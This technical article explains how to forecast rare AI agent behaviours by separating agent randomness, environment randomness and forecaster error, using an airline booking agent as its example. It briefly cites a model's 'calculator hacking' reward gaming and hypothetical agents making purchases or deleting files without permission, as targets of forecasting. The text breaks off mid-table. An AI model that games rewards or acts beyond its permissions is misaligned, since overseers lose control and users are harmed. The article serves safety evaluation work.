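# Separating agent randomness from environment randomness when forecasting what AI agents do

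## Behaviour forecasts and their three sources of uncertainty

A behaviour forecast is an advance estimate of how likely an AI agent is to do a particular thing, such as deleting a file it should have kept or spending money without permission. Developers use these forecasts when deciding whether to release a model, and an agent's overseers use them to decide how closely to watch it. The forecasts are uncertain for three reasons. The first is agent randomness, which means that an agent may act differently even when it has seen exactly the same things. The second is environment randomness, which means that the agent's surroundings vary, because tools fail, web pages change and users make odd requests. The third is model error, which means that the forecaster may have a wrong picture of the agent or its surroundings. In this term, "model" refers to the forecaster's description, not the AI model.

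OpenAI's forecasts for its model GPT-5.4 show why it matters which of these sources causes an error. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed their predictions before looking at the figures from real use. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that was first seen in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2. The size of this 21-fold error doesn't show what to fix, because the model might have been more erratic than the tests suggested, or the test conditions might have differed from real ones.

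### Agent, environment, run and trajectory

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) uses the example of an agent that books flights, which this section also uses. A user asks for a flight. The agent requests the user's ID, looks up the account in the airline's database, perhaps asks about dates or budget, searches for flights, and finally buys a ticket or gives up.

The agent is the language model together with the software that lets it act in steps through tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) calls that software a scaffold and treats every pairing of model and scaffold as a different agent. In its results, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a coding benchmark with one scaffold and 34.9% with another, so a forecast for Devstral-2 means very little without a specified scaffold.

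The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions. For the booking agent, that means the database, the search tool, the network and the human user. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given what the agent has seen so far. The model's weights, its settings and the scaffold together determine this rule, which nobody writes down.

A run is one attempt by the agent, from the first instruction to the end, and a trajectory is the full, ordered record of the actions and responses in that run. Two runs from the same starting point can produce very different trajectories. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated coding tasks ten times, the runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these small early differences grew into different strategies.

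### What a complete forecast states

A complete forecast names the behaviour, the number of runs, the conditions and the probability. "The booking agent has a 0.1% risk of buying without permission" can't be checked yet because it leaves out the number of runs and the conditions. A complete version would be that, over 10,000 runs with ordinary customers, the current search tool and purchases switched on, there is a 30% chance that at least one run contains a purchase the user did not approve. The behaviour also needs a definition tight enough that each run either contains it or does not. For example, forecasters need to decide before counting starts whether a purchase is "approved" if the user said "sounds good" to a different fare.

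A forecast should include the number of runs because a rare behaviour is more likely to appear at least once over more runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can still be almost certain to occur in use. The paper therefore forecasts the chance of at least one case among *n* queries.

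Conditions matter at least as much. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and their extrapolation isn't justified without that assumption. Even small departures from it can cause large errors. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless rewording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

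### The probability of a trajectory

Agent and environment take turns, so the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of agent terms and environment terms. Slightly rewritten, the formula that Oh and colleagues give is

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = P(E_0, O_0)\,\prod_{i=1}^{T} P(A_i \mid H_{i-1})\; P(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)$$

*T* is the number of turns, and the vertical bar means "given". *E*₀ is the starting state of the task, and *O*₀ is the user's opening request. *A*ᵢ is the agent's action at turn *i*, and *H*ᵢ₋₁ is the history, everything the agent has seen before that action, so P(*A*ᵢ | *H*ᵢ₋₁) is the policy. *O*ᵢ is the response to the action, which depends on both the action and *E*ᵢ, the state of the environment at that moment.

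Oh and colleagues write the agent's term with the state *E*ᵢ₋₁ and the latest response instead of the history used in the formula above. Their state combines the interaction log, which the agent can read in full, with the contents of the database, which it can see only through tool calls. An agent can act only on what it has seen, so only the history affects what it does. They also assume that the state changes by a fixed rule after each turn, so the change adds no factor to the product, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. If a fare can jump while the agent is deliberating, the product must include another environment term for the probability of that jump.

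The forecast is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that contain the target behaviour. Suppose the booking agent always begins with a search, the search tool times out in 2% of runs, and the agent buys from another site without asking in 5% of the runs with a time-out and in no others. The forecast is then 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one run in 1,000. The 2% is an exposure rate, which is how often a given situation arises in use. The 5% is a conditional rate, which is how often the agent shows the behaviour once the situation has arisen. A better search tool lowers only the exposure rate, while retraining the model to reduce the behaviour lowers only the conditional rate.

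Williams and colleagues base their method on this separation. They take real conversations with an earlier model, keep each one unchanged up to a user's message, and have the new model write the next response.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise. Because this definition depends on the modeller's position, people can disagree about which kind a given uncertainty is.

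Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. In their example, the wind load on a building varies by chance, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, so their description of that chance is itself uncertain. The booking agent's 5% also involves both kinds. If the agent is restarted from the same time-out, it will sometimes buy and sometimes ask, which is chance. A forecaster who has seen two unapproved purchases in 40 time-outs will estimate a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be 1% or 15%, and that uncertainty is due to ignorance.

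Every factor in the formula belongs either to the agent or to the environment, once the forecaster has said where one stops and the other begins. (The starting term counts as environment.) So a forecaster who does the arithmetic correctly and still arrives at a wrong probability must have described at least one of the two wrongly, whether through a bad number or by overlooking something that the number depends on. Model error is always an error about the agent or about the environment, and the three sources fill a table with four cells:

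| | Chance | The forecaster's ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | After the same time-out, the agent sometimes asks the user and sometimes buys | The forecaster puts unapproved purchases after a time-out at 5%, and the true rate is 15% |
| **Environment** | The search tool times out in some runs and works in others | The forecaster puts time-outs at 2% of runs, and on holiday weekends they reach 20% |

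*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty differently, equating aleatory uncertainty with randomness in the environment and epistemic uncertainty with the agent's own limits in reasoning. That suits the paper's purpose of building agents that notice their own doubts. For someone forecasting from outside, though, it leaves two of the four cells without a name: an agent that acts at random, and a forecaster who is misinformed about the environment. It also confuses the agent's ignorance with the forecaster's. If an agent lacks some fact and guesses wrongly in 5% of runs, its confusion is part of its policy, and a forecaster who has measured that 5% well is not ignorant of anything relevant.

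The amount of uncertainty from each source varies greatly from case to case. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs, although the software was reset to an identical state each time. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the whole spread to the agent. This slightly overstates the agent's share, because the software's timing could still vary after the reset, but the agent probably accounts for most of the spread. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports much less variation for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The agent attempted 50 computer tasks five times each and earned full credit every time on 42 and never on six, so whether it earned full credit varied on only two. Knowing that language models sample their words is therefore not enough to put a figure on agent randomness.

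The GPT-5.4 forecast was wrong mostly because of ignorance about the environment. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 itself on the openings of its own real conversations and compared the result with what it had done in use. Since the model and the conversations were the right ones, the remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulated and real conditions, such as tools whose state the simulation reproduced badly. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

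### Three readings of "one run in 1,000"

Suppose a forecaster tells the airline that each run has a 0.1% chance of an unapproved purchase, and the airline plans 10,000 runs. At least three different situations are consistent with the 0.1% estimate.

A forecast that an agent has a 0.1% chance of buying without asking can reflect three kinds of uncertainty. The agent may have a 0.1% chance of doing so in every run, whatever happens. Or it may have a trigger, so that it always buys without asking in 0.1% of situations, such as when the price feed sends a corrupted fare, and never does otherwise. Or the forecaster may be 99.9% sure that the agent never buys without asking, but give 0.1% credence to the possibility that training went wrong and it always does.

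The expected number of unapproved purchases is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 in all three cases. The chance of seeing at least one is another matter. For the evenly risky agent it is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

and the airline should count on roughly ten incidents. Under doubt it is 0.1%, because either all 10,000 runs contain an unapproved purchase or none do. For the agent with a trigger, everything hangs on how the corrupted fares come about. If each run has its own independent 0.1% chance of meeting one, the answer is again 99.995%. If the feed is either sound or broken for the entire batch, the answer drops to 0.1%, with clustered cases in between.

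An expected count is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one event. Angell and colleagues confuse the two in a footnote, where they treat a one-in-a-million risk over a million queries as giving a probability of 1. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The three cases differ mathematically in whether one run carries information about the next. If an evenly risky agent misbehaves today, the chance that it misbehaves tomorrow is still 0.1%. If the 0.1% instead reflects doubt about the agent, a single unapproved purchase raises it to 100%. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that lack of knowledge can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who has mislabelled the uncertainty may not notice. Dependence between steps can also make the forecast for a single run wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification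 for LLM Agents*, imagine an agent that takes two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

The cases also call for different tests. When the forecaster doesn't know whether an agent always or never misbehaves, one ordinary run settles the question. When an agent is equally likely to misbehave on every run, one run reveals almost nothing, and a tester needs thousands. To find a trigger, the tester has to send the agent a corrupted fare, but only needs to do so once.

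Real agents mix these patterns. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, and its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Much of that risk looks evenly spread, with a small chance of a harmful answer to each of a great many requests. The same researchers' finding about rewording points towards triggers as well. Jones and colleagues measure the two patterns separately. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets a single answer, while their "behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose chance of a bad output exceeds a set threshold.

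### Earlier versions of the problem

Several fields faced this problem before language models existed. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that chance variation between training runs made reported improvements hard to interpret. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces today's repeated testing of coding agents to that work. Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems, such as network protocols, model a system as a set of states with a probability for each move between them, then calculate the chance that it ever reaches a bad state. The result is exact for the model, but it is only as accurate for the real system as the probabilities they put in.

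Nuclear engineers faced that last difficulty publicly after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 plotted how often accidents of a given size would occur. A review committee's main criticism was that the curves were themselves uncertain. In response, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. For example, a forecaster can give the chance of heads on the next toss of a coin as one number, but forecasting the share of heads in 10,000 tosses requires a curve that shows how likely each possible share is. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, calls this format "probability of frequency" and considers it the most useful way of expressing likelihood.

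The single number is the average of the curve. Different curves can have the same average, so the curve can't be recovered from the number. For the evenly risky booking agent, the curve is a spike at 0.1%. For the doubtful one, the curve has 99.9% of its weight at zero and 0.1% at one, so its average is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1, which is also 0.1%.

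## Deciding what counts as the agent and what as the environment

A forecaster has to draw the line between agent and environment before measuring either, because exposure rates and conditional rates both depend on where the line is. Suppose the booking system contains a small routine that repeats a failed search once before reporting a time-out to the model. The first search fails in 10% of runs and the repeat fails in a fifth of those, so the model sees a time-out in 2% of runs. It then buys without asking in 5% of those runs. If the routine counts as part of the search tool, the exposure rate is 2% and the conditional rate is 5%. If it counts as part of the agent, the situation the agent faces is a failed first search, so the exposure rate is 10% and the conditional rate is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%. Either way, one run in 1,000 contains an unapproved purchase.

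The choice matters once part of the system changes. Suppose an engineer makes the routine repeat a failed search five times. If the forecaster counts the routine as part of the search tool, the 5% still holds, and only the time-outs need to be counted again, which is easy to do from the logs. If the forecaster counts it as part of the agent, the 1% is out of date, and measuring it again means watching hundreds of failed searches to catch a rare purchase. So it is usually better to put the parts that change often on the side whose rate is easier to measure.

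### The parts of a deployed agent

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, nearly always belong to the agent, so a forecast applies only to one version of the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a provider can update a model or the systems behind it while the customer's settings stay the same. An airline that can't keep the model on one version might treat the version as part of the environment and average its forecast over the versions it may receive, weighted by how likely each one is.

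Token sampling belongs to the agent too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and concentrates them on the highest-scoring options when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, of which denying the customer's request has the lowest score. With the scores unchanged, the probability of denial is 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5, 1.9% at 1 and 7.9% at 2. A forecast of a rare behaviour at one temperature is therefore no guide to its probability at another. If the sampler were counted as part of the environment, the "agent" would produce scores but take no actions, so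 it would have no conditional rate to measure.

The surrounding software is harder to place, because its effect depends on the model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, gave every model the same software so that differences in score would reflect the models. It also compared two ways of calling tools. Writing code instead of using a structured format raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score by 7.7 points and GPT-5.4's by only 1.2, while Kimi 2.6 did better with the structured format. A forecaster who treats the software as environment therefore can't measure its effect with one model and apply the result to another. Treating it as part of the agent avoids that mistake, but the forecaster must then estimate new conditional rates whenever the software changes.

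Memory that lasts from one run to the next can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. If it is part of the agent, the agent changes with use, and a conditional rate measured in its first week may not hold in its tenth. If it is part of the environment, the policy stays fixed and each stored note is a situation with its own exposure rate. One obvious note to look for is "this customer dislikes being asked to confirm." Counting memory as environment is usually better, because a tester can write such a note into memory and watch what the agent does. Under either choice, the forecaster can no longer treat runs as independent, because what happens in one can affect later ones.

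Tools normally count as part of the environment, so the forecaster can measure their failures without running the agent. Some tools contain their own language models, such as a search service that summarises its results. If the forecaster counts that service as part of the agent, its odd summaries become agent randomness, and the overseer may retrain a booking model that did nothing unusual.

Users are also part of the environment, but their behaviour depends on the agent's. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to play the user and had a second model judge whether this simulated user behaved coherently. Across 18 sets of runs, the simulated user's success rate correlated with the agent's at 0.81. They conclude that confused agents make the user behave less coherently. This is plausible because every agent faced the same simulator, but the judge caught only four of the ten user failures that a human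 annotator found. If the conclusion is right, a forecaster can't measure how often users give vague answers to one agent and assume the same rate for another. When real users approve purchases, the forecaster also has to choose whether to forecast what the agent proposes, which treats the approver as environment, or what the agent and approver do together, which treats the approver as part of the agent.

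When a forecast concerns one member of a team of agents, the other members count as part of the environment, and their messages are observations like any other. When it concerns the whole team, all the members count as the agent, so messages between them are no longer part of the environment. The separation between agent and environment is weakest when the team members share a model. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with a common training history may agree because they make the same errors. An update to the shared model also changes both the agent and its environment, so the forecaster has to measure the exposure rates and the conditional rates again.

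### Varying output at temperature 0

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

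The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The tokens' scores therefore shift slightly, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the one with the higher score can change. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

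A single different token can change much of the text that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. That is fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On a 500-problem test, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The variation on AIME disappeared when they ran the calculations with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

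Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes, and the answer affects whether the noise belongs to the agent or the environment. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the order in which parallel threads on the chip happen to run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result each time. It argues that the order changes because the batch changes with other people's use of the server. The stronger evidence supports this explanation, since all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical after the lab's engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues varied batch size and hardware rather than thread order, so its results fit either explanation.

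If other customers' traffic causes the variation, a forecaster can reasonably assign it to either the agent or the environment. If the forecaster counts the servers as part of the agent, they average over traffic, and the policy at the 103rd token is 99.2% "Queens, New York" and 0.8% "New York City", even though the temperature is 0. If they count traffic as part of the environment, the policy is deterministic again, but the agent's next action now depends on something outside its history, so they have to add traffic to the agent's term in the trajectory formula.

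Averaging is simpler and usually good enough if the tests run under the same mix of traffic as real use. It can go wrong when heavy traffic coincides with the situation of interest. On a holiday weekend, a rush of customers could make the search tool time out and also enlarge the batches, so a conditional rate measured on a quiet test server might not apply.

Raising the temperature doesn't remove the effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts through four models, varied the other prompts processed alongside them, and measured how much the token probabilities changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 changed much less. This is only partly reassuring for someone forecasting rare behaviour, because the study measured absolute changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the absolute change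 is tiny, but the behaviour that token starts becomes twice as common.

### Actions that change on the way

Sometimes the agent chooses one action and a different one takes place. Reinforcement learning researchers build this into video games as "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move instead of making the new one. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark and taxonomy of random environments, describe any such corruption with the formula

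$$P_{AD}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde a} C(\tilde a \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde a)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ the next state, *a* the action the agent intended and *ã* the action that takes place. *C*(*ã* | *a*) is the probability that the intended action turns into *ã*, and the sum runs over every action that might take place. For sticky actions,

$$C(\tilde a \mid a) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{I}\{\tilde a = a\} + \alpha\, u(\tilde a)$$

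where α is the chance of interference, the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise, and *u* gives the probabilities of the replacement actions. If the replacement is always the previous move, *u* puts all its weight on that move.

The booking agent could meet the same problem on a web page that shifts while it loads. Suppose the agent decides to click "buy" without approval in 0.1% of runs and "hold this fare" in the rest, but 1% of the "hold" clicks land on "buy" because the page shifts. The rate of unapproved purchases is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1%, and only about one purchase in eleven comes from the agent's own decision. The other ten count as environment randomness if the line is drawn at the model's output, but as agent randomness if it is drawn at the click that reaches the page. In the second case, an overseer may spend money on retraining that could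 prevent at most about one purchase in eleven. Drawing the line at the output works only if the logs record both the intended and the actual click.

Barsainyan and colleagues class this corruption as environmental and note that a learned model of the game makes biased predictions if it ignores the interference. A human forecaster can make the same error even when no web page is faulty. As Hydari and Iqbal describe, an agent's software has to parse the model's text into an action, and a parser that misreads the text will replace one action with another. The resulting harm depends on the environment. In the game Breakout, a wrong move left or right can lose the ball at once, while in Boxing the player can step back and recover.

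### Noise from the grader

A grader has to decide whether each run contains the target behaviour, and in large tests that grader is often another language model. Ma and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet grade the same recorded trajectories three times. Differences in grading alone gave the measured success rate a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When they repeated the whole test three times, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points, respectively.

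Subtracting the grader's share leaves a mix of randomness from the agent, the simulated user and the environment, because those full repeats started all three afresh. The subtraction is also unreliable with only three repeats. Variances from independent sources add, so it leaves a standard deviation of √(1.21² − 0.95²) ≈ 0.75 points for GPT-5.4, but for Kimi 2.6 the remaining variance is negative, because the full repeats varied less than the grading alone. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.70 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.4 and 4.4.

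Consistent errors by a grader can matter more than its noise. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded on 48.8% of tasks when Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded its trajectories, and on 58.5% when Qwen 3.5-397B graded the same trajectories. Ma and colleagues also compared the Sonnet grader with the majority view of three human experts on 100 trajectories. Sonnet passed two of the 56 that the experts failed, and failed 12 of the 44 that they passed.

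Error rates like these are tolerable for measuring success on ordinary tasks, but they would swamp a rare behaviour. Imagine a grader that looks for unapproved purchases, wrongly flags 3.6% of innocent runs and misses 27% of guilty ones. In 10,000 runs with ten real cases, it would flag about seven of the ten along with some 360 innocent runs. If *f* is the share of innocent runs it flags, *m* the share of guilty runs it misses and *q* the share of all runs it flags, the true rate is

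$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

However, the correction requires a very precise value of *f*. If the true rate is 0.1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in *f* is as large as the rate the forecaster wants to estimate. It is usually better to have people read every flagged run, though this won't recover the cases the grader missed.

The grader is generally part of neither the agent nor the environment, because it takes no part in the run. Its mistakes are model error, since they make the forecaster's picture of the run wrong. Counting them as agent randomness would make the agent look more erratic than it is, and counting them as environment randomness would wrongly suggest that better tools could help. However, a grader that acts during the run, for example by blocking purchases or sending work back to the agent, is part of the environment because the agent responds to its verdicts.

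### Chance relative to a description

Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the modeller's description, as a random seed illustrates. In token sampling, a fixed procedure generates the "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. In Hydari and Iqbal's support agent at temperature 1, the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and any draw above about 0.98 leads to a denial. If the seed produces 0.99, the agent will deny this request every time it restarts from the same seed and input, as long as the servers add their numbers in the same order. Someone who knows the seed can be certain of the denial, while someone who doesn't should give it a probability of 1.9%. Adding the seed to the description therefore changes this uncertainty from chance to ignorance, even though the agent is the same.

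Restarting an agent a hundred times with the same seed gives the same run each time, so it counts as only one observation. If the airline used one seed for all its bookings, every run with the same history would also end the same way, and a risk that had been spread evenly across those bookings would affect either all of them or none.

The same reasoning applies beyond seeds. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) relates an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman in which two classes of object overlap when a program measures one feature. The overlap looks like chance until the program measures a second feature, which separates the classes. Similarly, an airline that rents a model can only treat server traffic as chance, but the provider could log every batch and explain each flipped token.

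Several researchers think that dividing uncertainty into chance and ignorance suits language models and agents badly. Lin and colleagues cite Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), who argue that even a separate number for each may not be enough for agents. Lin and colleagues themselves object that tools blur the division. If a search tool returns a stale price, the error is chance from the agent's point of view at that step, but the agent can remove some of the doubt by querying the tool again, so the same noise also looks partly like ignorance. They add three sources of uncertainty to the usual two: tools and environments, uncertainty that builds up over a run, and other agents. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way split "too crude" and instead sort uncertainty by where it enters: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the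 choice of tokens.

These objections apply most strongly to a single confidence score attached to a model's answer, the subject of much of this literature, and less to a forecast made from outside the model. The list from Ou and colleagues records where uncertainty enters, and both chance and ignorance can enter at each place, so a forecaster can use the two schemes together. The list covers the model's text but not tools or users. Uncertainty that builds up over a run isn't really a separate source, since it is earlier uncertainty carried forward. Lin and colleagues keep the old distinction because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. An ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, and a missing fact calls for a search.

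That suggests a modest reply to the critics, which is that a forecaster needs only an explicit division that suits the decision at hand, not one that holds for every purpose. An airline deciding whether to run 10,000 bookings next week can treat something as chance if it can't find it out or control it by then, and as ignorance if a test could still settle it. The drawback is that two forecasters who draw their lines differently can't compare conditional rates until one converts to the other's terms, which is possible only if both have written down their assumptions.

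### A checklist before measuring

Five entries are enough for most forecasts. The unit of exposure is what the rate is measured per, such as a run, a tool call or a time-out. Without it, rates of 0.1% and 5% can seem to contradict each other when the first is per run and the second is per time-out.

| To write down | For the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Event | A purchase goes through for a flight and fare that the user did not accept, as judged by a person reading the log |
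| Boundary | Agent: one model version, its sampling settings, its servers and the software that parses its output. Environment: the search tool with its retry routine, the web page, the database, stored memory and users |
| Unit of exposure | One run for the overall forecast, and one time-out seen by the model for the conditional rate |
| Held fixed | Model version, temperature, software and permission to buy |
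| Left to vary | Seeds, server traffic, time-outs, misplaced clicks, the contents of memory and what users ask for |

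## Measuring the agent's own randomness

Testers measure an agent's randomness by putting it in the same situation more than once. They can rerun whole tasks, restart the agent partway through a recorded run, or compare two agents that receive the same random numbers. Each method holds different things fixed, which determines how much of the variation comes from the agent.

### Repeated full runs

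For repeated full runs, the tester resets the environment to a saved state, gives the agent the same first instruction, lets it run to the end and notes whether the event occurred. The tester then repeats this with a new random seed. The model version and settings also stay fixed, but everything that happens after the instruction can vary, including the tools' responses.

Bjarnason and colleagues did this with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub with automated tests that check each fix. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Someone who runs the benchmark once before a change and once after it can therefore easily mistake luck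 for improvement. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference is Δ, each version needs about

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

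The standard deviation of 1.5 points is for an average over 500 problems, where most of the good and bad luck cancels out. Results on individual problems vary much more. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. It therefore solved 37.4% of problems in some attempts but not others.

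Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation. The standard deviation stayed the same for two of the six pairings of model and scaffold and rose for the other four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the rises may be chance, but variation clearly remained, partly because of rounding on the servers. DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other, while Devstral-2's hardly moved. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to reduce variation may therefore measure an agent that performs differently from the one customers will use.

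### Measures of consistency

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs on a task, its per-task rate is *p* = *c*/*m*. Two common measures extend this to several attempts. For one task, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. The first formula counts the ways of picking *k* runs that all failed and divides by the ways of picking any *k* runs. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, note that when *k* equals *m*, pass@*k* is simply 1 for a task with any success and 0 for the rest. Collecting more than *k* runs makes the estimate less dependent on a single lucky attempt.

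The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance in success rate between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. The consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that approves three of five identical refund requests scores 0.04.

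Suppose two booking agents each attempt four tasks, ten times per task. Agent A succeeds 10, 8, 2 and 0 times, and agent B succeeds five times on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@2 | 59% | 78% |
| Pass^2 | 41% | 22% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.72 | 0 |
| Average consistency score | 0.68 | 0 |

A second attempt helps agent B much more than agent A, because each of B's attempts is like a fresh coin toss. Agent A mostly repeats its earlier result, so knowing the task helps a lot in predicting its outcome.

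A forecaster can use the same formulas for misbehaviour by counting the target behaviour instead of success. Pass@*k* then becomes the chance that at least one of *k* runs on a task contains an unapproved purchase. The consistency score is much less useful because it is close to 1 for any rare behaviour. When a behaviour goes from occurring in 0.1% of runs to 1%, the score only falls from 0.996 to 0.960.

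The score is more informative for ordinary success and failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used it as one of 12 measures to compare 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Consistency was low on both. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to disruption and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose considerably.

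Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score well because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score for it. Running each task only five times also inflates the score, by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5 on average, where *p* is the agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

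### Interpreting intraclass correlations

An agent's ICC can rise even as its results on the same question become more erratic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question. GAIA has three levels, and Level 3 is the hardest. The table gives their ICCs and the chance that, of two runs on the same question, one succeeds and the other fails. This chance is 2σ_w², calculated from the variances they report.

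| GAIA level | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Two runs disagree, GPT-4o | Two runs disagree, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.561 | 0.774 | 16% | 11% |
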